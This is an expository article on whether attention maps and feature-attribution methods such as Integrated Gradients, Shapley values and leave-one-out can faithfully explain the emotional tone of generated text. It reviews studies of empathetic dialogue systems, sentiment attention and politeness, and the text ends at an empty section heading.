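# Can attention maps and feature attribution explain why a generative model chose an emotional tone?

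## What it takes to explain an emotional tone

Language models and image generators produce output with an emotional tone, which is the emotional quality of the whole output as judged by readers or a classifier (a program that sorts texts or images into categories). A reply can sound warm, a story angry, a picture mournful. Two kinds of tools are meant to trace such output back to the input. Attention maps colour parts of a text according to numbers the model computes while it runs, and feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Both produce a highlighted text that people can take in at a glance. Whether the highlighted words caused the tone is a separate and difficult question.

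In an invented exchange with a chatbot, the system prompt, a standing instruction the developer places before the conversation, is "Be warm and brief." A user writes, "My dog died this morning. What do I do with his bed?" The reply begins "I'm so sorry." If a highlighting tool colored "died" deep red, most people would accept that as an explanation of the reply's tone, but whether they should depends on how the model came to write those three words.

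### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If $x$ stands for the prompt (the system prompt and the user's message together) and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product of single steps:

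$$P(\text{reply}) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

In each factor, the reply tokens to the right of the bar are the generated prefix, the part of the reply that the model has already produced. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that each of these tokens is both an output and an input. When the model generates "sorry", its input includes "I'm so", and a reply that opens with "I'm so" has few businesslike continuations.

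Today's chatbots run on transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model), and a stack of layers revises it. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

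$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the same stream once attention has made its addition. Every layer adds to the stream and none wipes it clean, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

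Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the stream at every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, converts the results into shares, and uses the shares to average the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

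The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If the scaled comparisons are 2 for "died", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "morning", with no other tokens, softmax raises $e$ to each number and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each of these attention weights is the share of one token's attention, within one head, that goes to another token. An attention map colours the text according to these weights.

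An attention weight is a mixing proportion. The 0.67 on "died" means that two thirds of the mix comes from the value vector at that position. It doesn't show how large that vector is, which way the head then pushes the stream, or whether any later layer uses the result. By the middle layers, that position can also hold information that earlier heads copied from "My dog" and "Be warm", because a chatbot's tokens can draw on everything before them.

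In the original transformer, the encoder alone produces 48 grids of attention weights for a single sentence, one for each of the eight heads in its six layers. Anyone who shows a single picture has therefore picked one head or averaged over several. Vaswani and colleagues still hoped that attention might make models easier to interpret, and they noted that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences.

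The other half of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It expands the vector (to 2,048 numbers in the original model), passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result to the original length. The expanded vector's entries are called neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention roughly routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts. Attention maps don't show what the MLPs do. This matters for tone because Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, searched a small Llama model for the parts behind emotional wording and found influential neurons as well as influential attention heads.

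In a chatbot, the prompt and reply form one sequence, and each token attends to tokens within it. Other models process the input and output separately and connect them through cross-attention, in which the output being generated attends to the encoded input. The original transformer, a translation model, encodes the source sentence in one half and writes the translation in the other. Its cross-attention takes queries from the translation, and keys and values from the encoded source. Image generators commonly use cross-attention to connect regions of a picture with words in the prompt.

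Feature attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributes to a chosen output quantity. One way to do this is to blank out a word and measure how much the quantity changes. The scores can be shown as colours over the input to make a saliency map, which can look just like an attention map even though its scores are calculated differently.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

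An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for distinguishing the two because many researchers had conflated them.

The map with "died" in red is plausible, because a death calls for condolence and a friend would react to that very word. But the map is unfaithful if "died" made no difference to the tone. This could happen if the developer's instruction, "Be warm and brief", makes the model open with "I'm so sorry" even when a user reports a broken toaster. A second map might leave "died" pale and colour "his" instead. Few people would find that map convincing, but it would be the faithful one if changing "his bed" to "the bed" were enough to make the reply businesslike.

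People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being accurate. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

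The risk of mistaking a plausible explanation for an accurate one is probably greater with tone than with most outputs. Readers already know which words in the user's message are sad, so they would be convinced by a program that coloured words from a fixed list of sad vocabulary, even if it had no connection to the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any map will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies what it explains. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and say a method might be good enough for the sentiment of film reviews but fail at question answering. Results on sentiment may likewise not carry over to tone, because a sentiment classifier labels text it is given, while the chatbot in the example writes its own.

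### The deletion test

Since looking cannot settle the matter, researchers intervene. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered most, and a claim of that kind has testable consequences. The deletion test removes the highest-scored input parts and measures how much the output quantity changes. If $f(x)$ is that quantity for the full input and $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored tokens, the result is

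$$f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k)$$

and a large drop counts in the map's favour. A companion test, sufficiency, keeps only the highest-scored tokens and checks whether the quantity holds up without the rest.

Feature attribution can be run on generated text in two ways. One is to delete "died" from the prompt and measure how probable the original reply, "I'm so sorry", is now. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), $f$ is often the log probability of a fixed response. The other is to have the model write a new reply to the shortened prompt and rate its warmth. Nguyen warns that these two methods measure different things. The difference is large for tone, because a new reply can leave out "I'm so sorry" and be just as kind.

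Deleting a word also damages the input. Without "died", the prompt becomes "My dog this morning. What do I do with his bed?", which almost nobody would write, and the model may respond by asking what happened. That response is less warm, but perhaps because the model is confused, and the test cannot distinguish this from the effect of removing the bad news. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends natural substitutes, such as replacing the name of one city with another. But substitutes add their own meaning. Replacing "died" with "moulted" turns the question about the bed into one about cleaning.

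Whether an explanation is judged faithful can depend on the removal method. In *ICE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate such explanations, results for different removal methods differed by up to 44 percentage points. Of 56 English configurations that used deletion, 18 were "anti-faithful", meaning they did worse than a random baseline. *ICE* recommends always using at least two removal methods and a random baseline. Its figures concern prediction changes in general, but the choice of removal method should matter at least as much for tone, and may well matter more for a quantity as vague as warmth.

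Emotional tone can depend on how words combine. "My phone died" describes a nuisance and "my dog died" a bereavement, so the sadness comes from "dog" and "died" together. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps assume each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they do not endorse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that avoid this assumption by scoring pairs of tokens or of longer phrases. In Sun's own experiments, word highlights that did well on faithfulness measures were not necessarily good indicators of whether a model had used the documents it was given. Those experiments dealt with factual context, but an explanation of tone could similarly earn a good deletion score and still be wrong.

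### Why a tone is harder to explain than a word

These methods suit questions with a one-word answer. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we need to explain the probability of "Paris" at one position. Tone is spread across a whole reply. The warmth of the reply to the dog's owner comes from "I'm so sorry", perhaps from a later "there's no hurry", and also from what is left out, such as a bulleted list of disposal options. Barez and colleagues count this among the limits of the whole field. Most current methods for tracing a computation inside a model identify what produced one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to isolate and summarise.

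Attribution methods explain a number, so a reply's text must first be converted into one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls a function that does this a "scalarizer". Because tone is a matter of degree, the number can be a tone score, such as a classifier's rating of the reply from 0 (cold) to 1 (warm). The choice of classifier partly determines the explanation. If the classifier scores the word "sorry" as warm but doesn't detect understatement, the attribution map will show which parts of the input led the model to write "sorry".

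Finally, a model can express the same tone in different words. Miglani and colleagues extended Captum, an open-source explanation library, to generative models, and when the user supplies a target text, their software explains the log probability of that exact text. Suppose that with the full prompt the model writes "I'm so sorry" with probability 0.6 and "Oh, that's heartbreaking" with probability 0.2, and that without the words "and brief" the two probabilities are swapped. The log probability of "I'm so sorry" falls by $\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.2 \approx 1.1$, so "and brief" receives a high score, even though the combined probability of the two condolences is 0.8 either way. The score accurately reflects a change in phrasing, but would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of warmth.

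### Where the tone could have come from

At least five things could have made the reply warm: the user's news, the system prompt, the words already written, random sampling, and training. They can act together. For example, an instruction to be warm only affects a model trained to follow instructions.

The user's news is the obvious explanation for the tone, and some direct evidence supports it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was very close to the example: a dog had died that morning, and the user asked what to do with his things. In another set, eight messages gave different news but all ended with "What do you think?" The reply to someone whose boss had fired them after fifteen years opened with sympathy, while the reply about 3,000-year-old honey opened with delight. These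 are single short continuations, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

The evidence for the system prompt is more systematic. Wang and colleagues wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events without using emotion words such as "happy" and "sad", and instructed the model to respond to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. It expressed the requested emotion 98.85 percent of the time, according to another language model whose labels the researchers checked by hand. The tone followed the instruction even though the event stayed the same. "Be warm" is a much milder request than "be disgusted", but it could plausibly have produced the condolence by itself.

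Attribution methods can estimate how much a model's next word depends on the words it has already written. Nguyen applied one such method to factual answers of at most 16 tokens from a small open model, counting every token in the model's input. The part of the answer already generated received 29 percent of the total attribution, the user's question 25 percent, the system prompt 10 percent and formatting tokens 36 percent. Because the answers were short and factual, these figures are weak evidence of how much a long, consoling reply depends on its own opening.

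Unless the software always takes the most probable token, it samples one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a single draw can change all the text that follows. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They went back to each token in a finished answer, swapped in other likely tokens, and had the model complete the text many times. In one question about an actress, the completions favoured the correct name up to the 34th token and then switched abruptly to a wrong one. Some of these switches happened at punctuation marks. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes the same pattern of long stable stretches separated by sudden changes. Both studies tracked answers rather than tone, which may change more gradually. Still, from the same prompt, a reply to the dog's owner that happened to start with "You" could easily continue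 "could wash it and donate it".

Training is the easiest cause to overlook because it is the same in every conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When told it was basically perfect, the earlier version said it was flattered, while the finished version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The researchers also measured emotion vectors, directions in the model's internal activations that each correspond to one emotion concept, just before the reply. Post-training had raised the activation of gloomy and reflective vectors and lowered that of exuberant ones, and the shifts on neutral prompts closely matched those on emotionally charged prompts (a correlation of 0.90). The paired replies are only a few examples, but the words in a user's message cannot explain a shift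 that is much the same whatever the user writes.

A map over the prompt can highlight only the system prompt and the user's message. It can't show the influence of the text the model has already generated, chance in sampling, or training, and it will still highlight some words when one of these was responsible for the tone. In an attention map, this happens because each head's weights always add up to 1. If the message is about a dog's death, there is a fair chance that "died" will be among the highlighted words.

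## Published attention maps of emotional text, and how readers judge them

Researchers published attention maps of emotional replies well before today's chatbots existed. *EmpDG* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a dialogue system meant to respond with empathy and includes two such maps to give an idea of how it worked. The researchers trained the system on 20,724 conversations in which one crowd worker described an emotional situation and another replied.

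### Two maps from EmpDG

EmpDG is a transformer with two encoders. One encodes the whole conversation, and the other encodes only a list of its emotional words, which a program compiles from words in an emotion lexicon (a dictionary that labels words with the feelings people associate with them) and adjectives the lexicon lacks. The decoder, which generates the reply, draws on both encoders through cross-attention. Another component predicts which of 32 emotions the user is expressing, and the decoder receives this prediction as if it were the first token of the reply.

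Li and colleagues compare EmpDG's cross-attention weights with those of MoEL, a rival system that blends several decoders, each specialised in one emotion. In their first example, a user is grateful for their family because of an incident with a friend. MoEL answers, "Yeah, it is good about being a while." EmpDG answers, "That is good. What kind of incident?" Li and colleagues attribute the better reply to EmpDG's additional attention to emotional information.

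The second user writes, "I recently had a scary experience. I heard gunshots on my street." MoEL puts most of its attention on "scary", then replies, "Oh my god, I am not sure what I would be scary." EmpDG replies, "Oh no, I am sorry to hear that. What happened?"

Li and colleagues call MoEL's reply inappropriate, even though its attention map would look fine on its own: the model attends heavily to "scary", the word most people would probably choose to set the tone of the reply. Heavy attention to the right emotional word is evidently not enough to produce a fitting tone. Anyone who explains EmpDG's condolence by its attention to emotional words also has to explain why the same attention did so little for MoEL. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, in which two additional networks scored EmpDG's replies, partly by comparing them with what the user said next. They conclude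 that this taught EmpDG to respond with more empathy. So they explain the first example by attention and the second mostly by training, which attention maps don't show.

MoEL's map might still explain something narrower than tone, such as why the word "scary" appears in its reply, since attention may well have helped to carry it there. One could also argue that "Oh my god" has the right tone and the rest is just bad grammar. Two printed examples can't settle this, because Li and colleagues did not change the attention weights to see whether the replies changed.

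EmpDG's condolence could have other causes. One is the guessed emotion, which enters through the decoder's own input and so bypasses the cross-attention from reply to message. Another is that the condolence is a stock phrase. Li and colleagues also tested a plain transformer with no emotion component, and when a user told it about a promotion, it replied, "I am sorry to hear that." If a model for this task can produce that sentence in response to good news, its appearance after the gunshots needs less explaining than the map suggests. The list of emotional words for the gunshots message is also odd, because it contains "scary", "experience", "heard" and "street", but not "gunshots".

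The two systems also differed less than the examples suggest. Three annotators rated replies to 100 conversations for empathy on a five-point scale, and EmpDG averaged 3.58 against MoEL's 3.47. When Li and colleagues removed the fine-grained emotional information from EmpDG, it identified the user's emotion correctly slightly less often (32.8 percent of the time, down from 34.3) and its replies became less varied. They report no empathy ratings for the reduced version, so it is unclear whether the emotional words made the replies more empathetic.

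### Attention and emotional vocabulary

In *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) looked for the same pattern across whole datasets rather than in two examples. They trained transformers to judge emotion in human-written text on two tasks. The first was to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The second was to rate, every few seconds, how positive or negative a person felt while telling a story from their own life, a quantity psychologists call valence.

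With six layers of eight heads each, there was no single attention map to inspect, so Wu and colleagues devised a way of combining them. They start with one unit of attention at the top of the model and pass it down, layer by layer, in proportion to the weights:

$$A^{l}_h(i) = \sum_j \alpha^{(l)}_h(i \to j)\, A^{l+1}_h(j)$$

Here $A^{l}_h(i)$ is the amount that reaches position $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\alpha^{(l)}_h(i \to j)$ is the share of position $j$'s mix that came from position $i$. For example, a model with one head might process two words, "sad" and "film". If the upper layer assigns 0.7 to the first position and 0.3 to the second, and those positions took 0.9 and 0.4 of their mix from "sad", then "sad" receives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The method omits, by design, the MLPs and the residual connections, which carry the residual stream past each attention step.

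Wu and colleagues then compared each word's average score with a lexicon of nearly 14,000 English words that volunteers had rated for valence from 1 to 9. If attention favours both positive and negative words over neutral ones, the scores should be high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle. They fitted a quadratic curve, and its squared term was positive for the reviews (0.283) and the life stories (0.242), both with p below 0.001. In the life-story model, one head gave 24 percent of its attention to very negative words, while the others averaged about 15 percent.

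This pattern is real, and it supports a claim much better than a pair of hand-picked sentences does, but it still only describes where attention goes. The review model chose the right one of five labels only 47.5 percent of the time, and the averages include the sentences it mislabeled. High attention to emotional words therefore coexisted with many wrong answers, much as it did in MoEL.

Wu and colleagues also computed gradient scores, which measure how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector. These scores showed no clear U-shape on either task. Wu and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that looking at attention alone may be useful. It could equally mean that the output was sensitive to words that people don't find especially emotional, in which case the attention map would be more intuitive but less accurate. The lexicon only records how volunteers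 feel about words, so it can't be used to tell which reading is right.

The same team went further in *Attention Uncovers Task-Relevant Semantics in Emotional Narrative Understanding* (Nguyen, Wu and Ong, 2021), which used the life stories again with a different kind of model and also deleted words. A recurrent network, which processes words in order, encoded each five-second window of a story, and a single attention layer combined the results. The team built six versions, each using word vectors from a different existing model. The best reached a concordance of 0.65 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and an average human rater scores 0.50.

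The researchers removed between one and ten of the most-attended words from each window and compared the drop in concordance with the drop from removing the same number of random words. In the version using GloVe vectors, removing the top word lowered concordance from 0.60 to 0.38, and removing the top two lowered it to 0.31. In the BERT version, removing the top word lowered it from 0.69 to 0.58. Across the whole range of removals, concordance fell significantly more with attended words than with random ones in five of the six versions.

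GPT-2 was the exception. Its most-attended words carried little emotional meaning, and deleting them hurt performance no more than deleting random words. Nguyen and colleagues say they don't know why, but suggest that this version may have relied more on other parts of the model, such as the word vectors. Poor performance doesn't explain this well, since the ELECTRA version did slightly worse at the task and still showed the usual pattern. GPT-2 is the only one of the six source models designed to write text one token at a time, as chatbots do. However, one case is too few to generalize from, and the team measured attention in a layer they added on top of GPT-2, so the result isn't evidence about the heads inside it.

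For five of the versions, the highlighted words did matter to the ratings. But comparing them with random words is a weak test, because emotional words are bound to matter when the task is to rate emotion. A fixed dictionary of emotional words might have passed it too. A stronger control would delete equally emotional words that had received little attention. If deleting those hurt the ratings as much, the attention weights would add nothing to the dictionary.

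None of these models generated a reply, and a chatbot that identifies an emotion correctly still has to choose a tone for its reply. If a customer writes "I am furious", the model may answer calmly, apologetically or with irritation, and high attention on "furious" would be compatible with any of these. Nguyen and colleagues' design was also unusually favourable to using attention as an explanation, because everything the model used from a window had to pass through one weighted average, which is not the case in a transformer.

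### Politeness and attention

Zarra and Chiheb (2025) came closer to the question of tone in generated text by asking how the politeness of a prompt affects both attention and output. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, summarise the study. Zarra and Chiheb ran 150 pairs of prompts through DistilGPT2, and polite prompts produced a statistically significant 14.1 percent gain in "linguistic sophistication". They proposed that politeness markers act as a bias term in the attention calculation, in other words as something added to the raw comparison scores before softmax turns them into shares. They also analysed attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread:

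$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

where $a_i$ are the attention weights. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give an entropy of about 0.83, and three equal weights give the maximum of 1.10.

The entropy of an attention map is a poor guide to what a tone came from, because it doesn't depend on which tokens get which weights. A map with 0.67 on "please" and one with 0.67 on a comma can have identical entropy. Maximum entropy also rises with the number of tokens, and polite prompts tend to be longer, so any comparison has to account for length. More importantly, adding "please" can change both the attention pattern and the reply without the first causing the second, so seeing them change together doesn't establish that attention caused the change in the reply.

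Mehta and colleagues list further limits. DistilGPT2 is an 82-million-parameter model from 2019, very different from the systems people now talk to, and the study sorted prompts only into polite and impolite, in one language and without any conversation history. In their own experiments on five newer models and three languages, the most effective level of politeness varied with both model and language, which is a reason to doubt that one small model's attention is representative of other models. Sophistication is also different from warmth, since a legal threat can be very sophisticated.

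### Reader judgements

So far, attention maps have mostly been judged by the researchers who made them, but some studies have asked other people. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Pappas and Popescu-Belis had people rate how important each sentence was to a product review, and found that the ratings correlated strongly with a classifier's attention. In another study, Donkers and colleagues used highly attended sentences from reviews to explain product recommendations, and users in a preliminary survey found them relevant and helpful. A sentence such as "the battery lasts two days" can be useful to a shopper whether or not it caused the recommendation.

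*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) includes a user study in which participants judged correctness more directly, and for generated text. The 88 participants worked at a large technology company and described themselves as machine-learning practitioners. They saw news articles with model-written summaries, and saliency maps that coloured the parts of each article by their contribution to the summary. In paired comparisons, they chose which map better explained how the model had generated the summary, and which they preferred.

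In one comparison, some maps explained the log probability of the original summary, while others used only the text and explained how similar the summary remained when parts of the article were removed. Participants judged the text-only maps more faithful by 57 percent to 35, and preferred them by 64 to 31. In a second comparison, significantly more participants judged the C-LIME method more faithful than the L-SHAP method (p = 0.011). Yet the two were almost level in removal tests on the same model and dataset, with L-SHAP marginally ahead (13.8 to 13.6).

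When asked specifically about faithfulness, experienced practitioners thus saw a difference that the removal tests did not detect. They may have noticed something real that the tests missed, or they may have responded to how the maps looked. The paper acknowledges that its user study measures how well people think a method explains the model, not necessarily how well it does. It still concludes from the first comparison that working without access to probabilities may sometimes make explanations no worse, which follows only if perceived faithfulness corresponds to actual faithfulness.

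The study compared genuine attribution methods with one another, so it does not measure how easily a map could fool someone. To find out whether readers overtrust heat maps, an experimenter would have to mix in maps known to be wrong, such as ones that highlight striking words at random, and check whether readers' confidence fell.

Tone would probably make the readers' job harder, because they can trace a phrase in a summary to a sentence in the article, but a mournful reply has no matching sentence. The researchers also chose articles that avoided sensitive issues, so participants saw few distressing words that might sway them.

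### How much agreement is worth

Agreement with human intuition has some value. Random weights would not have produced Wu and colleagues' U-shaped curve, so training must have given their models attention patterns that separate emotional words from neutral ones. Intuition may also serve as a rough screen. Among Nguyen and colleagues' six versions, the one whose highlighted words looked wrong was also the one where deleting them made no special difference, so someone debugging a model could reasonably start with a map that looks strange.

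It is a much weaker guide when the map looks right. Suppose that in conversations like the one about the dog's bed, a tool highlights "died" 90 percent of the time when the news caused the warm tone, and 80 percent of the time when the system prompt caused it. Someone who initially thinks the two causes equally likely should, on seeing "died" highlighted, raise the probability that the news was responsible from 50 percent to only about 53 percent, because the tool usually highlights the word in both cases.

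Choosing methods by readers' approval could even favour the wrong ones. Readers who expect the sad word to be highlighted would give a low rating to a faithful map that left "died" pale, and a developer who relied on those ratings would end up with a method that highlights "died" every time.

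## Theory: which question an attribution score answers

Two saliency maps can differ and both be right, because they often measure different things, although readers usually compare them as if they measured the same thing. What a map measures depends on its formula, the number used to represent the output, and which parts of the text can receive a score.

### Four formulas

As before, $f(x)$ is the output quantity for an input $x$, which here has $n$ parts, and $a_i$ is the score of part $i$. In the first two formulas, $x_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ at the model's input.

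The cheapest method, input times gradient, multiplies each token's vector by the gradient, the rate at which $f$ responds to it:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

It estimates how much $f$ would drop if the vector shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same as at the actual input.

That assumption often fails. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it raised $f$. A tone score can easily behave like this. If a reply is already as warm as the classifier can rate it, a slight change to "died" doesn't change the rating, so the word gets a score near zero.

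Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated Gradients measures how much each part contributes to the change in $f$ between the baseline and the actual input, and the scores add up to the whole change, a property called completeness:

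$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The baseline for text can be all-zero vectors. The line from this baseline to the actual input passes through points that don't correspond to any real word. Nguyen cites work showing that a different path produces different scores.

Leave-one-out applies the deletion test's subtraction to one part at a time, which it removes or replaces:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus \{i\})$$

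An ablation score measures how much $f$ would fall if a single part of the input were missing. Miglani and colleagues warn that it may miss interactions between parts, because the method removes only one at a time.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. If $f(S)$ is the output quantity when only the parts in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

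$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts. This is the average rise in $f$ when part $i$ joins the others, over every order in which the parts could arrive. Shapley values are also complete. An exact calculation for 20 parts needs $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, so software usually samples some of the orders.

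Even two complete methods can assign credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because only a change in $x_1$ would move the output. The Shapley method splits the credit equally because neither input raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". A reply might behave like this function if it were only as warm as the weaker of two cues.

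All four formulas assume that the same input always gives the same $f$. Chatbots usually sample their replies, and *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values can then fail. A word with no influence could receive a nonzero score because the model happened to write a warmer reply on one run than on the next. The *llmSHAP* software can store the result for each combination of parts and reuse it. The calculation is then consistent, but the stored reply may still be atypical of the model.

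### The Attribution Contract

A chatbot's tokens are both outputs and inputs, so a request to explain "the output" is ambiguous. Nguyen proposes that researchers state five choices alongside any set of scores, and calls this statement an Attribution Contract.

| Choice | Options for the reply to the dog's owner |
|---|---|
| Model score | The probability of "sorry", its log probability, or the raw number from which the model computes it |
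| What stays fixed | Nothing, or the words "I'm so" |
| Output to explain | The word "sorry", or the whole reply |
| Generation process | One token at a time, or repeated refinement of a whole draft, as in diffusion language models |
| Eligible features | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the generated prefix |

Nguyen illustrates the effect with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token can receive a score, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive a score, the attribution shifts to "black".

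Someone who saw only the first map might conclude that the English sentence had little to do with "noir". Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, the mistake of reading scores on the generated prefix as if they measured the prompt's influence. The same mistake would be easy to make about tone. The dog's death may be the reason the model wrote "I'm so", but a map for "sorry" would probably colour "I'm so" most deeply, and a reader might decide that the model consoles people out of habit.

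Fixing the prefix avoids this mistake but can hide the prompt's influence on the prefix itself. Suppose the model opens with "I'm so" with probability 0.60 when the message reports the death and 0.03 when it doesn't. After "I'm so", it continues with "sorry" with probability 0.95 if the death is in the message and 0.80 if not. With the prefix fixed, the news raises the log probability of "sorry" by only $\ln(0.95/0.80) \approx 0.17$. For all three words together, the increase is $0.17 + \ln(0.60/0.03) \approx 3.17$. Nearly all of this increase comes from the prefix, so a map of one late word can make the prompt look almost irrelevant to a tone it largely determined.

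Nguyen measured how much such choices matter in the same experiment that gave the generated prefix 29 percent of the attribution and the user's question 25 percent. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the model OLMoE on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. When Nguyen fixed the prefix and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt's tokens by score also changed. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and only about half of the five highest-scored tokens stayed in the top five.

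The choice of model score had a similar effect. Nguyen computed attributions for the same answer tokens using their probability, their log probability and their logit, the raw number that softmax converts into a probability. The rank correlations were 0.57 between logit and log probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability. The first two are easy to understand, because a token's logit doesn't depend on the other tokens' logits, while its probability does. A prompt word that raised the logits of all possible next tokens equally would get credit for the logit but none for the log probability.

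The third correlation is more surprising, since probability and log probability always rank candidate tokens in the same order. At any single point, their gradients differ only by a factor equal to the probability. However, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and this factor changes along the path.

These figures come from one method and short factual answers. But these choices probably matter at least as much for tone, because a longer reply has more prefix to include or exclude, and tone can be measured in more ways than a factual answer.

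### Three candidate tone scores

The log-odds of a condolence against a neutral opening is the simplest candidate for a tone score:

$$S_1(x) = \log \frac{p(\text{“I'm so sorry”} \mid x)}{p(\text{“You could”} \mid x)}$$

It requires no sampling or classifier, but it measures only the opening, so a model that wrote "I'm so sorry, but I can't help with that" would get the highest score.

Another candidate is the log probability of the whole reply, the quantity that Miglani and colleagues' software explains:

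$$S_2(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Prompt words that have nothing to do with tone also affect this score. If the reply discusses the bed, deleting "bed" from the prompt might lower $S_2$ by 6, while deleting "died" lowers it by 3. The map would then colour "bed" more deeply, even if the reply was kind only because of the death.

The third candidate has the model write $m$ new replies and averages a classifier's ratings $w$ of their warmth:

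$$S_3(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} w\big(y^{(k)}\big)$$

$S_3$ is closest to what people mean by tone, because it is computed on whole replies and treats two equally kind replies alike. It misses whatever the classifier misses, and estimating it takes many replies. Suppose one prompt produces a warm reply 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent. With 25 replies to each, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points, as large as the difference. With 400 replies to each, it falls to 2.5 points. Gradient methods are also awkward to use with $S_3$, because picking a token is a discrete step with no gradient. Leave-one-out and Shapley values suit it better in practice.

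*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* shows that the map depends on which score is used to compute it. For summaries and answers to questions, log probability and scores based on text similarity gave clearly different rankings of the parts of the input. Maps also tended to do best in removal tests that used the same score as the map. A map based on log probability could therefore pass a log-probability test even if the parts it ranks highest have no effect on warmth. None of the scores in that comparison measured emotional quality.

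For dialogue, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, scored every pair of a word in the message and a word in the reply. One version of their method adds the message word to random subsets of the other words and averages the change in the reply word's log probability, much as a Shapley value does. But they used a reply written by a human, because a sampled reply contains errors that build up as the model generates it.

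This is reasonable for studying how a model connects a message with a good answer, but poorly suited to explaining tone. If the human consoled the dog's owner but the model would have written something brisk, the scores explain a condolence the model wouldn't have offered.

### Contrastive attribution

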